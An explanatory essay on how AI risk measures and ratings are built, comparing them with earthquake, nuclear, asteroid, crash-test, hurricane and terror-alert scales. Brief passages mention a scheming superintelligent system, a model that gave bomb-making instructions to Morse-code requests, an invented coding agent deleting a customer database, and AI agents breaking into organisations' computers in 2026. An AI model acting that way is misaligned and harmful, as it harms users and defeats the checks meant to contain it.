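# How measures and ratings of AI risk are developed, and when

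## What is an AI risk measure?

An AI risk measure is a defined procedure that turns observations about artificial intelligence into a number or a level. The observations can be test results, accident reports, a company's published safety policies or specialists' estimates. The result can be a percentage, a letter grade, a severity level from one to five or a sum of money per year. AI companies, insurers, governments and independent evaluators (people or organisations that test AI models or examine how developers handle safety) all produce such results. Most are described as measures of risk, but many measure something narrower, such as how well a model does on a test of hacking skill.

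### Risk and its ingredients

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? An analyst answers with a list. Each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst line down produces a curve that shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage.

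People often shorten this to probability multiplied by consequences. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, gives that version first. The result is an expected value, in euros per year for example. Kaplan and Garrick thought the multiplication misleading. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep the curve, and to use a family of curves to show how unsure the analyst is about it.

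They also answered critics of a large American reactor study, who objected that nobody can list every scenario, by proposing to add a line for "everything else" and argue openly about its probability. This works only because they took probability to be a degree of belief, which an analyst can state for events that have never happened. Risk therefore depends on who is assessing it. A man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have said it was safe to reach in.

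A hazard is something that could cause harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, crossing the ocean in a rowing boat is very risky and crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth is much less so, although the ocean is the same hazard in both cases. For an AI model, the hazard often lies in a capability, meaning what the model can do when it tries or when someone makes it try. Propensity is what the model tends to do in ordinary use. According to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, evaluators test capabilities to find the hazard and need propensities to judge how likely the hazard is to cause harm.

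Exposure is how many people, systems or assets a hazard can reach, and for how long. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) takes the idea from climate science, along with vulnerability, which is whatever makes the exposed people easier to hurt. Krisper (2021) notes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that the car industry's safety standard lets engineers measure exposure either by how often a dangerous situation arises or by the share of driving time it takes up, and that switching between them can change the score entirely.

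Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an example of a risk assessment entry for a language model. The hazard is text whose biases harm some groups of people and favour others. It becomes a risk only once the analyst assigns it a severity ("critical") and a likelihood ("occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten). Khlaaf also argues that a system can be dangerous while doing exactly what its makers intended, so testing whether it follows their wishes is not enough to show that it is safe.

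The meanings of "risk" and "hazard" are far from settled. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that one international standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes unexpected benefits, while another confines it to the probability and severity of harm. They prefer the second definition for the most capable AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a similar question about whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in itself or only in a superintelligent system that schemes.

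In practice, most measurement covers only capability. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Tiers* that this is because capability tests are fairly simple to run and don't require uncertain estimates of likelihood and severity. But a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack doesn't measure the attackers' skill or the quality of the defences.

### Measures, ratings, thresholds and standards

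Refrigerator regulation illustrates the differences between a measure, a rating, a threshold and a standard. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, mention that American law caps the electricity a refrigerator of a given size may use in a year, and that test procedures and labelling rules accompany the cap. The procedure that produces a figure in kilowatt-hours is a measure. If a label sorted refrigerators into a few grades for shoppers, the grade would be a rating. The legal cap is a threshold, a value at which some action becomes compulsory. The test procedure is a standard once many manufacturers and laboratories agree to use it.

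*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA rates each AI model on a five-level scale according to its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A business unit's leader must approve a detailed assessment at level 4, and an independent committee must do so at level 5. This is a rating with thresholds, but it is one company's procedure, so it isn't a standard in the sense used for the refrigerators.

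### What one may do with the numbers

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist Stevens distinguished four kinds of scale by the arithmetic each permits. On a nominal scale, numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as in his example of the hardness of minerals. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, as with degrees Celsius, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one length can be twice another. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sums up his rule as using only calculations whose results still hold after a change from one legitimate numbering to another.

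Severity levels and letter grades are ordinal, which makes multiplying them a problem. Suppose two hazards each have a likelihood and a severity rated low, medium or high. One analyst numbers the three levels 1, 2 and 3. Another numbers them 1, 2 and 5, which is equally legitimate because it keeps the same order.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Product with 1, 2, 3 | Product with 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
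| Software deletes files | Medium | Medium | 4 | 4 |
| Software leaks passwords | Low | High | 3 | 5 |

The two analysts have the same information, but the first would fix the deletions first and the second would fix the leak first. Averages don't help, because they also depend on the numbering. The two hazards tie at 2 with the first numbering, but with the second the leak averages 3 and the deletions average 2.

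This mistake occurs in real schemes. Krisper retells an example involving an American military standard that rates hazards by frequency and severity. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The standard would arguably rate the first "medium" and the second "high", even though the first leaks 52.5 pounds a week in total. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical tables of this kind can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. The tables can do worse than chance when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe.

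NVIDIA's detailed assessment has the same problem. Its five-level rating takes the highest of three levels, which requires only that the levels be in order. But the detailed score, from 1 to 64, multiplies likelihood by severity by "observability" (how hard the hazard is to detect and predict). A "high" probability therefore counts exactly four times as much as a "very low" one, even if the real ratio is ten thousand. Severity is the sum of how long the harm lasts and how fast it sets in, so it leaves out the number of people hurt. No combination of the listed levels can produce the template's sample score for disinformation, 49. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact figure matters little and that engineers need the comparison between risks. That would be a good defence if multiplying kept the risks in the right order, but the table above shows why it may not.

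Averaging is just as common. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a non-profit's grading of AI companies, gives xAI 71% for defining how much risk it will tolerate, the average of its scores of 90, 75 and 50 on three criteria. How meaningful that average is depends on whether a step from 50 to 75 counts for as much on one criterion as on another.

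Stevens nevertheless allowed that "illegal" statistics such as averages of grades often lead to useful results, and he attributed their error to unequal steps between grades. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson went further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting that his scheme ignores decades of progress in data analysis. The point seems fair for school marks. Averaging risk levels is more problematic because the steps are often enormous. Khlaaf's "occasional" level alone covers a hundredfold range of probability.

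Expressing a guess as a decimal does not make it a measurement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers rating capability, autonomy and outside access from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that this would not create a shared empirical scale. Test percentages can mislead in a less obvious way. A model that solves 60 of 100 problems has solved twice as many as one that solves 30, but it is not necessarily twice as able, since the last problems may be far harder than the first.

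### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeated or independent measurements agree. Piorkowski and colleagues say that the value should stay the same if the system has not changed, no matter who measures it. A measure is also valid if it captures what it claims to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. An AI test can likewise give consistent scores that reflect practice at that kind of test more than the ability it is meant to measure.

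The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes three ways for validity to fail. A test may measure test-taking tricks instead of the real capability (weak internal validity), its results may not carry over from the laboratory to ordinary use (weak external validity), or it may fail to capture the abstract quality it was designed to measure, such as deceptiveness (weak construct validity). The document concludes that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack "standardisation, repeatability, and precision". It mentions that different tests of an AI system's values can give very different results because of simple choices in experimental design, and that one system gave out bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after its release.

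That judgement dates from 2025. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, but measurement has changed more slowly. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still found little research explicitly about measures of risk from the most capable AI, and they found that some work reports scores with hardly any explanation of where they come from.

### What gets the rating, and when

Measures of AI risk can rate five different kinds of object. Some rate an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Others rate a model, the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, or the deployed system around it, which includes its user interface, content filters and access to other software. A filter can make a system safer without changing the model. The Future of Life Institute's percentages rate developers on their policies and practices. The fifth object is the overall state of the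 world, whose risk is not simply the sum of the other ratings. Caputo and colleagues observe that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, while most discussion is about one company at a time, and that systems from different companies may interact in unforeseen ways.

An incident's severity can be known only after the event, and only if someone reports it; the public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports. A rating made before harm occurs has to rely on tests, scenarios and expert judgement. The *Singapore Consensus*, drawing on an earlier international report, describes the resulting dilemma, in which early precautions may prove unnecessary but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. Caputo and colleagues propose rating each system repeatedly, from before training until after release, so that later evidence can correct the first estimate.

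### One coding agent, five results

In this invented example, a coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on its customers' computers. Evaluators trying to bring out the underlying model's full ability find that it solves 70 of 100 computer break-in exercises. The finished product refuses 98 of 100 plainly criminal requests and receives an A. Its developer receives a D because it publishes no risk thresholds and admits no outside auditors. In March, the agent deletes a customer's database, a backup restores it within a day, and a reviewer rates the incident level 2 of 5. An insurer expects 30 such deletions a year at €20,000 each, plus a 1-in-200 yearly chance that attackers turn the agent against its customers at a cost of €400 million. The expected loss is €0.6 million + €2 million, or €2.6 million a year.

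| Result | What it rates | Question | Scale | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score, 70% | The model | What can it do when pushed? | Ratio for exercises solved, not for ability | Before release |
| Refusal grade, A | The deployed system | What does it do when users ask for help with a crime? | Ordinal | Before or after release |
| Developer grade, D | The company | How well does it manage risk? | Ordinal | Any time |
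| Incident severity, 2 of 5 | One event | How bad was it? | Ordinal | After harm |
| Expected loss, €2.6 million a year | The system and all its customers | How much will it cost in an average year? | Ratio | Before harm, with later corrections |

Buyers who read the measures correctly will feel reassured if they see only the A and the level 2, but not if they see the 70% and the D. The A doesn't cover the deleted database, because that customer hadn't asked for anything criminal. Most of the expected loss comes from an attack that has no severity level because it has never happened.

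The results can also change separately. If the developer doubles its number of customers, the expected loss roughly doubles and the other four results stay the same. If it publishes thresholds and gives auditors access, the grade may rise from D to B without any change to the software. If it stops the agent from deleting databases, the expected loss drops to €2 million, but the March incident remains a level 2 and the model is still just as good at breaking into computers.

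## What led other fields to measure risk?

Other fields had to put numbers on danger long before AI companies did, and most went through two delays. People knew about a hazard for years, sometimes centuries, before anyone measured it usefully. Once a measure existed, people often took years to start using it. Six cases have well-known histories: earthquake magnitude, the international scale for nuclear events, the Torino scale for asteroids, American crash-test ratings, hurricane loss models, and the American colour-coded terror alert, which the government dropped after nine years.

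### Earthquake magnitude

In the early twentieth century, scientists compared earthquakes by intensity, which describes how strongly the ground shook at a particular place and what damage the shaking did there, so one earthquake has many intensities. In *An Instrumental Earthquake Magnitude Scale*, Richter (1935) wanted a number for the earthquake itself, because soil and depth distort intensity reports and many earthquakes in southern California happen under the sea or where almost nobody lives.

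Charles Richter developed his earthquake magnitude scale to grade earthquakes for a catalogue, not in response to a disaster. He was a young research assistant at the California Institute of Technology's seismological laboratory, which was about to publish regular catalogues of 200 to 300 earthquakes a year. The staff needed "some means of grading them on a non-arbitrary basis", as he put it in a 1980 interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *From the Archives* (2017).

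The laboratory had seven stations with seismometers of the same design. Richter took the earthquakes of January 1932 and plotted the logarithm of the largest swing on each record against the station's distance from the earthquake. The curves ran roughly parallel. If one earthquake produced three times as large a swing as another at 75 kilometres, it also did so, more or less, at 200 kilometres. He could therefore define a standard earthquake and rate all others against it:

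M = log₁₀ A − log₁₀ A₀

Here A is the largest swing at a station, in millimetres, and A₀ is the swing that the standard earthquake would produce at the same distance. In Richter's example, a station 225 kilometres away records a swing of 5 millimetres. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70, and his table gives −3.68 for the logarithm of A₀ at that distance, so the magnitude is 0.70 − (−3.68) = 4.38. One more unit of magnitude means a swing ten times as large.

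Richter then checked whether different stations gave similar magnitudes for the same earthquake. For an earthquake on 15 February 1932, six stations between 39 and 345 kilometres away gave magnitudes from 3.13 to 3.54. He had hoped only to separate large, moderate and small earthquakes, and wrote that precision was "neither expected nor required", but the method could distinguish as many as fifteen grades. He still published magnitudes only to the nearest half-unit, and warned that an earthquake's true energy could differ by more than a factor of three from the estimate based on its magnitude.

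Richter's scale served researchers who were compiling a catalogue and, as he also mentioned, a curious public. The Long Beach earthquake of March 1933 probably helped publicize the scale, but it came too late to have prompted its invention. According to Roos, Richter was already the best-known seismologist in southern California when his paper appeared. By 1954 he and his colleague Beno Gutenberg had published magnitudes for large earthquakes around the world. *The Richter scale*, a later technical review, calls his scale the forerunner of every magnitude scale in use.

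Its main defect appeared at the top end. Richter's method depends on waves that last about a second, while the largest earthquakes put much of their extra energy into slower waves. Readings therefore level off near magnitude 7, however large the earthquake. Hanks and Kanamori (1979), in *A Moment Magnitude Scale*, solved this by starting from the seismic moment M₀, which depends on the size of the fault that slipped, how far it slipped and how stiff the rock is:

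M = ⅔ log₁₀ M₀ − 10.7

The 1952 earthquake in Kern County, California, had a moment of about 2 × 10²⁷ dyne-centimetres, which gives a magnitude of 7.5, compared with 7.2 by Richter's method. Hanks and Kanamori chose their constants so that the two scales would agree on moderate earthquakes and people could keep using the old numbers.

Even so, official adoption was slow. The US Geological Survey made moment magnitude its preferred figure in a policy that was in force by 2008 and probably dates from 2002. The policy advises staff to say just "magnitude" to the public, because most people find the differences between methods confusing.

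### The nuclear event scale

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2010) says the scale was developed in 1990, "in the aftermath of the Chernobyl accident." France had set up a national severity scale in 1987, and the international one drew on it extensively, according to *The INES scale of nuclear incidents and accidents*, a page by the French nuclear regulator, ASN. Japan had a similar scale. The international group of experts first met in 1989, according to the NRC, the American regulator.

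The two sponsors were the OECD agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which belongs to the United Nations system. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Matters Relating to Nuclear Safety* (1992) reports that 32 countries took part in a trial of the scale in 1990 and 1991. In early 1992, the sponsors invited all countries to adopt it, and more than 30 had done so by July.

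INES has seven levels, with 1 to 3 called "incidents" and 4 to 7 called "accidents". An official rates each event by its effects outside the site, its effects inside the site, and the damage to "defence in depth", the series of safeguards that must all fail before anyone outside gets hurt. The event receives the highest of the three ratings, which is valid on an ordinal scale.

INES ratings are based on reports from plant operators rather than produced by an instrument. By the end of May 1992, the system had received reports of 132 events. Of these, 86 were serious enough to be given a level, none above level 3, and 83 got their level because of weakened safeguards. So in its first two years, INES mostly rated near misses. The IAEA also admitted that some countries were still reluctant to report. ASN warns that there is no strict relationship between the number of minor incidents and the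 probability of a serious accident, and that nobody should use the ratings to compare countries.

The nuclear event scale INES was meant to help officials, journalists and the public understand each other quickly. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014) recommends against using the ratings to decide on an emergency response, because people must take protective action before anyone knows how bad the accident is.

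The accident at Fukushima in Japan showed how hard it can be to rate an accident quickly. An earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant's cooling systems and instruments on 11 March 2011. The loss of cooling alone justified level 3, but nobody knew how much fuel had melted or how much radioactive material had escaped, so the right rating could have been anything up to level 7. Japan's provisional rating on 18 March was level 5. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) counts eight ratings for events at Fukushima Daiichi and a neighbouring plant. On 12 April, Japan replaced its level 5 with a provisional level 7.

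*INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), an announcement by Japan's industry ministry, METI, explains why Fukushima received a Level 7 rating. Two official estimates put the release at 3.7 × 10¹⁷ and 6.3 × 10¹⁷ becquerels, a unit of radioactivity, after converting it to an equivalent amount of radioactive iodine. Level 7 starts at several times 10¹⁶. Chernobyl released 5.2 × 10¹⁸, so Fukushima received the same level with 7% to 12% of the release. INES therefore has a ceiling, which its designers set deliberately, unlike the one on Richter's scale.

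The IAEA later advised countries to announce a minimum rating ("at least level 3") when they can't give a proper one, and to base a single rating on the total release when several reactors on one site leak. It also warned that frequent changes may make people think nobody understands the situation. That warning is hard to follow while an accident is developing, because the estimate should change whenever important evidence arrives.

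### The Torino asteroid scale

The Torino scale is the clearest case of a measure that existed before there was demand for it. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the idea in 1994. Fellow astronomers turned it down the next year, the Los Angeles Times' *The Odds of Getting Hit by an Asteroid* reports. Binzel expected better searches to soon make discoveries of close-approaching asteroids routine, so astronomers would need a consistent way to announce them.

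Two embarrassments followed. In March 1998, astronomers suggested that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit Earth in 2028, and the New York Post ran the headline "Kiss your asteroid goodbye", according to SpaceDaily. Astronomers then announced a possible impact by another asteroid, 1999 AN10, and quickly retracted the announcement, according to the European Space Agency. Binzel presented a revised scale at a workshop in Turin (Torino in Italian) in June 1999. On 22 July, MIT News reported that the International Astronomical Union, the astronomers' world body, had endorsed it. Binzel thought XF11 would have scored only 1 out of 10.

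A Torino level combines the probability of an impact with the energy it would release, and runs from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (certain global catastrophe). In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel acknowledged that there is no perfect way to turn several dimensions into one. Critics complained that the scale was scaring people, MIT News reported, and astronomers rewrote the descriptions of the levels but kept the numbers.

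In 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the scale. It was about 50 metres across, large enough to destroy a city. Live Science's *'That's Zero Folks!'* reports that NASA's estimate of the chance of an impact in December 2032 rose from 1.2% in early February to 3.1%, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8% on 18 February, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. Observations with a large telescope in Chile halved that estimate the next day. By 24 February the probability was 0.004% and the level was 0.

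It is normal for the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise before it falls. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a long stretch of space. If that stretch is 80 times as wide as Earth, Earth lies inside it and every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1 in 80. If new observations shorten the stretch to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or about 3.1%. A further observation may then show that Earth is outside the stretch, which reduces the chance to almost nothing. People who take each rise as bad news will therefore often worry needlessly.

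The two space agencies gave different probabilities but the same level, because both figures were well above the 1% needed for level 3. With coarse grades, experts who differ slightly can still agree on the grade. There was also a set procedure for telling the people who might have to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) went to the United Nations office for outer space and to a group of space agencies that plans missions against asteroids.

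### Crash-test ratings

According to *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023), car accidents accumulated slowly until the press, the public and regulators could no longer ignore them, without a single disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Academic researchers studied which parts of a car injured people in crashes, and manufacturers responded with changes such as safer door latches. In 1959, American insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which became an independent research organisation.

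A 1972 federal law required the government to give car buyers information about safety. The government published its first crash-test results for buyers in 1979. Engineers crashed cars into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour, 5 miles per hour faster than the legal safety test required, with instrumented dummies in the front seats. The results were technical figures, such as the forces on a dummy's head and chest. Few buyers could understand them, and after a request from Congress, the government introduced star ratings in 1993.

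Each star rating covered a range of estimated injury risk. For a frontal crash, five stars meant a 10% or lower chance of serious injury, and one star meant 46% or higher. Shoppers saw an ordinal rating, but they could look up the probabilities to see how four stars differed from five. Most of the AI grades in the previous section don't correspond to estimated probabilities like these.

The insurers' institute began publishing its own frontal ratings in 1995, using a crash in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. Frazier writes that the institute has changed its tests when manufacturers learned to do well on the old ones and when new features brought new problems. Unlike an earthquake scale, a car test becomes less useful over time because carmakers respond to the results.

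### Hurricane loss models

American insurers knew that hurricanes were dangerous, but until the late 1980s they mostly estimated future losses from their own past claims. This works for kitchen fires, which happen every day, but a severe hurricane may hit a given stretch of coast only once in a century, and by then the coast may have ten times as many houses. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling company Applied Insurance Research in 1987, offered estimates based on simulated storms instead.

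To build a catastrophe model of this kind, modellers use the historical record of hurricanes to estimate how often storms reach each part of the coast and how their size, speed and strength vary. The computer uses these estimates to simulate a year of storms. It calculates the wind at each insured building, uses a formula to estimate the damage, and adds up the cost. It repeats this for thousands of simulated years. If losses exceed $20 billion in 100 years out of 10,000, the estimated chance of such losses in any one year is 1 in 100. Doing the same for every amount produces the curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted.

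Insurers had little interest at first, because the models implied losses far larger than any they had paid. Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992. Within hours, Clark's company estimated that insured losses might exceed $13 billion, which many in the industry thought absurd. The eventual total was about $15.5 billion, and several insurers went bankrupt. After that, insurers and the companies that insure them started to use models routinely.

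Hurricane Andrew both frightened the model's users and tested the model in public. The XF11 asteroid scare showed that astronomers needed something like Binzel's scale, but it gave no evidence that his version would work. Even Andrew was weak validation, since a model can be right about one hurricane and badly wrong about the next.

### The colour-coded terror alert

The American government introduced its Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks. Its five levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Officials were supposed to consider how credible, well corroborated, specific and imminent a threat was, and how serious the consequences might be. They had no formula for combining these factors, and much of the evidence was secret.

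The national level never fell below yellow. For years it alternated between yellow and orange, and red applied only once, in August 2006, to flights from Britain. The scale gave little information because it mostly used only two of its five levels. If the government announced orange and no attack followed, outsiders couldn't tell whether the warning had been mistaken or had prevented an attack.

Federal agencies used the levels to decide which protective measures to take, but the advice to the public was mostly to be vigilant, whatever the level. In April 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat and have an expiry date.

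Intelligence agencies can't count foiled plots the way seismologists count earthquakes, and nobody knows how to solve that problem. But in 2002 the government could have chosen the written alerts instead of a single national colour, which implied a comparison between this month and last month that officials had no way to make.

### How long it took

The dates of the earthquake, nuclear-event and asteroid scales come mainly from documents written at the time. The other dates are the commonly cited ones and are a little less certain. Bond ratings, nuclear risk assessment and software vulnerability scores are included only for their dates.

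| Measure | Hazard recognised | Measure invented | Wide adoption | Years from recognition to invention | Years from invention to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake magnitude | Antiquity | 1935 | 1954 | Centuries | 19 |
| Moment magnitude | – | 1979 | 2002–2008 | – | 23–29 |
| Nuclear event scale | 1957 | 1990 | 1992 | 33 | 2 |
| Torino asteroid scale | 1980 | 1994 | 1999 | 14 | 5 |
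| Crash-test ratings | 1959 | 1979 | 1993 | 20 | 14 |
| Hurricane loss models | Antiquity | 1987 | 1992 | Centuries | 5 |
| Terror alert (dropped 2011) | 2001 | 2002 | 2002 | 1 | 0 |
| Bond ratings | 1873 | 1909 | 1936 | 36 | 27 |
| Nuclear risk assessment | 1957 | 1975 | 1995 | 18 | 20 |
| Software vulnerability scores | 1988 | 2005 | 2007 | 17 | 2 |

The dates in the recognition column depend most on judgment. The nuclear date is that of the fire at the Windscale reactor in England, the asteroid date is that of the theory that an impact killed the dinosaurs, and the crash date is that of the founding of the insurers' institute. Someone else could move each of these dates by a decade. Terrorism is dated to 2001, though it was not new then.

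Dating adoption also requires choosing an event that counts as adoption. The events used here are a world catalogue for Richter's magnitudes, an official policy for moment magnitude, formal acceptance by more than 30 countries for INES, the astronomers' endorsement for the Torino scale, and the first star ratings for crash tests. An endorsement is easier to get than daily use, so the Torino scale's five years may make its adoption look faster than it was. If the first published results counted as adoption for crash tests, the time to adoption would be zero instead of 14 years.

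Still, the last column shows a pattern that doesn't depend on differences of a year or two. INES and the terror alert spread quickly because the organisations behind them could ask their own members or staff to use them, whereas Richter, Binzel and Clark had to persuade people they had no authority over.

### Invention and adoption have different causes

Among the six cases, a flow of similar events prompted people to create a measure at least as often as a disaster did. Richter had hundreds of earthquakes a year to sort, Binzel expected a stream of asteroid discoveries, and Clark had decades of storm records and a computer to process them. All three lacked a consistent way to compare so many similar items. INES and the terror alert are the exceptions, since both followed a disaster.

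Shocks matter more for adoption. Astronomers declined Binzel's scale in 1995 but accepted a version of it in 1999, after the XF11 and AN10 scares. Binzel had revised the scale in the meantime, which may partly explain its acceptance. The Planetary Society's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* calls the 1999 version a "reformulation" of his original ideas. The hurricane models are a slightly better example, because insurers changed their minds about much the same product within a short time.

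Fields sometimes change how they measure or rate risk without a shock. Seismologists had known for decades that the old method of measuring magnitude failed for the largest earthquakes, and USGS, which had the authority to choose the method, eventually switched to moment magnitude. American cars got star ratings for safety because Congress wanted results that were easy to understand.

It helps to have a measure ready when a shock comes. The asteroid scale was endorsed 16 months after the XF11 headlines, and insurers turned to existing models soon after Hurricane Andrew. There was no international scale for nuclear accidents when Chernobyl happened, and countries didn't adopt one, INES, until 1992. Diplomacy explains part of the difference, because getting dozens of governments to agree takes longer than convincing an insurer that has just had huge losses. The American government produced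 a terror alert system within six months of the September 11 attacks, but that left no time for a trial like the two-year one INES went through.

### Five conditions, tested

Five things might explain why a measure succeeds: a shared instrument or repeated data, a triggering event, a user with a decision to make, a body that brings the parties together, and agreement on what to count. None of them is clearly present in every successful case.

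| Case | Shared instrument or repeated data | Triggering event | User with a decision | Convening body | Agreement on what to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake magnitude | Yes | No | Partly | Not at first | Yes |
| Nuclear event scale | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Torino asteroid scale | Yes | For adoption | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Crash-test ratings | Yes | No single event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
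| Hurricane loss models | Yes | For adoption | Yes | No | Yes |
| Terror alert (failed) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

A triggering event is neither necessary nor sufficient for a measure to succeed. Earthquake magnitude had none, and the terror alert failed despite having the largest. The same is true of a convening body, since the hurricane models spread through a market and the terror alert had White House backing. A convening body seems to matter most when many parties must use the same scale at the same time, as with INES.

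It is harder to judge how much it matters that a measure's users have a decision to make. Insurers had to set prices and car buyers had to choose a car, and in both cases a wrong number would cost somebody money or worse. But the Richter scale and INES both survived, even though Richter's first users mainly wanted to fill in a catalogue and the IAEA discourages using INES for the most urgent decisions. A measure that people use only to communicate may last a long time because nobody loses much when it is wrong. Decisions may therefore do more to keep a measure accurate than to keep it in use.

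Shared data and agreement on what to count fit the cases best. The five measures that had all or most of both survived, while the terror alert had neither. INES meets these conditions least well of the five, because it relies on operators' reports and human judgement. But its users' manual defines each criterion in detail, so officials who disagree about a rating are at least applying the same definitions. Richter had an easier task because he measured the width of a line on paper, which is hard to dispute.

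People can agree to measure something observable before they agree on how well it represents the danger they care about. Richter called his definition partly arbitrary and would have preferred a scale of physical energy, but he didn't have the data for one. Car engineers measure forces on a dummy rather than a person. The terror alert instead rated the danger directly.

### How far the comparison goes

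Six cases are too few to test five conditions properly, especially when only one of the cases is a failure. Anything the terror alert lacked and the others had will look like a cause of success, including many things that aren't in the table. The conditions also came from thinking about famous cases like these, so it's no surprise that some of the conditions fit.

Measures that lasted are over-represented too. The Richter scale has had histories written about it, but few people outside computer security remember the American government's computer security ratings of the 1980s. Richter mentions a colleague, Maxwell Allen, who had been rating large earthquakes by a similar method for some time. The method had not caught on, apparently because it was laborious and gave too few dependable results. There may be many more such attempts, and any that had excellent data and clear definitions would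 weaken the case for those two conditions, which otherwise look the strongest.

The most serious difference from AI is how fast AI changes. Measuring faults and asteroids doesn't change them, so after a delay of 20 years seismologists still had the same kinds of earthquakes to measure. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why AI standards have been slow to emerge. People don't agree on what AI is, and the technology changes so fast that a standard tied to one design may soon be useless. The paper also reports that a new American workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12 years. A measure of AI risk that took as long would arrive several generations of models too late.

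Cars are a closer comparison to AI than earthquakes are, because manufacturers redesign cars in response to tests. But Frazier, who proposes an AI testing body modeled on the insurers' one, concedes that car crashes are immediate, visible and have causes the public understands, while some harms from AI may take years to develop and puzzle even experts. Car researchers could also learn from thousands of wrecks before they designed their ratings. Waiting for that much data on the worst outcomes people fear from AI would defeat the purpose of measuring the risk.

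## What has prompted AI risk measures so far?

AI companies, governments and non-profits began to measure AI risk before any AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl or Hurricane Andrew. Their first measures, between 2023 and 2025, mostly followed rapid technical progress, political pressure and international summits. In mid-2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of real organisations. Governments and companies responded mainly by planning regulators, audits and reporting duties, and much less by developing new ways to measure the risk.

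### Frameworks and grades, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, President Biden met seven AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards. A week later, four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023) linked the move to growing scrutiny from government and society. The four aims Anthropic listed at the launch were safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge, and using AI to address society's biggest problems, and did not include rating the risk of models.

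Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. A safety framework sets out what a developer will do if its models become dangerous. It typically names capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger precautions once a model has them. According to *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a UK government document, the government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit it was hosting on 1 and 2 November. OpenAI published its framework in December.

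At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies formally promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. Neither summit followed an AI disaster, but each probably helped by giving companies a date by which having nothing to show would look bad.

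Britain also set up a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. By February 2024, it had begun testing advanced models before their release. With its American counterpart, it published test results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

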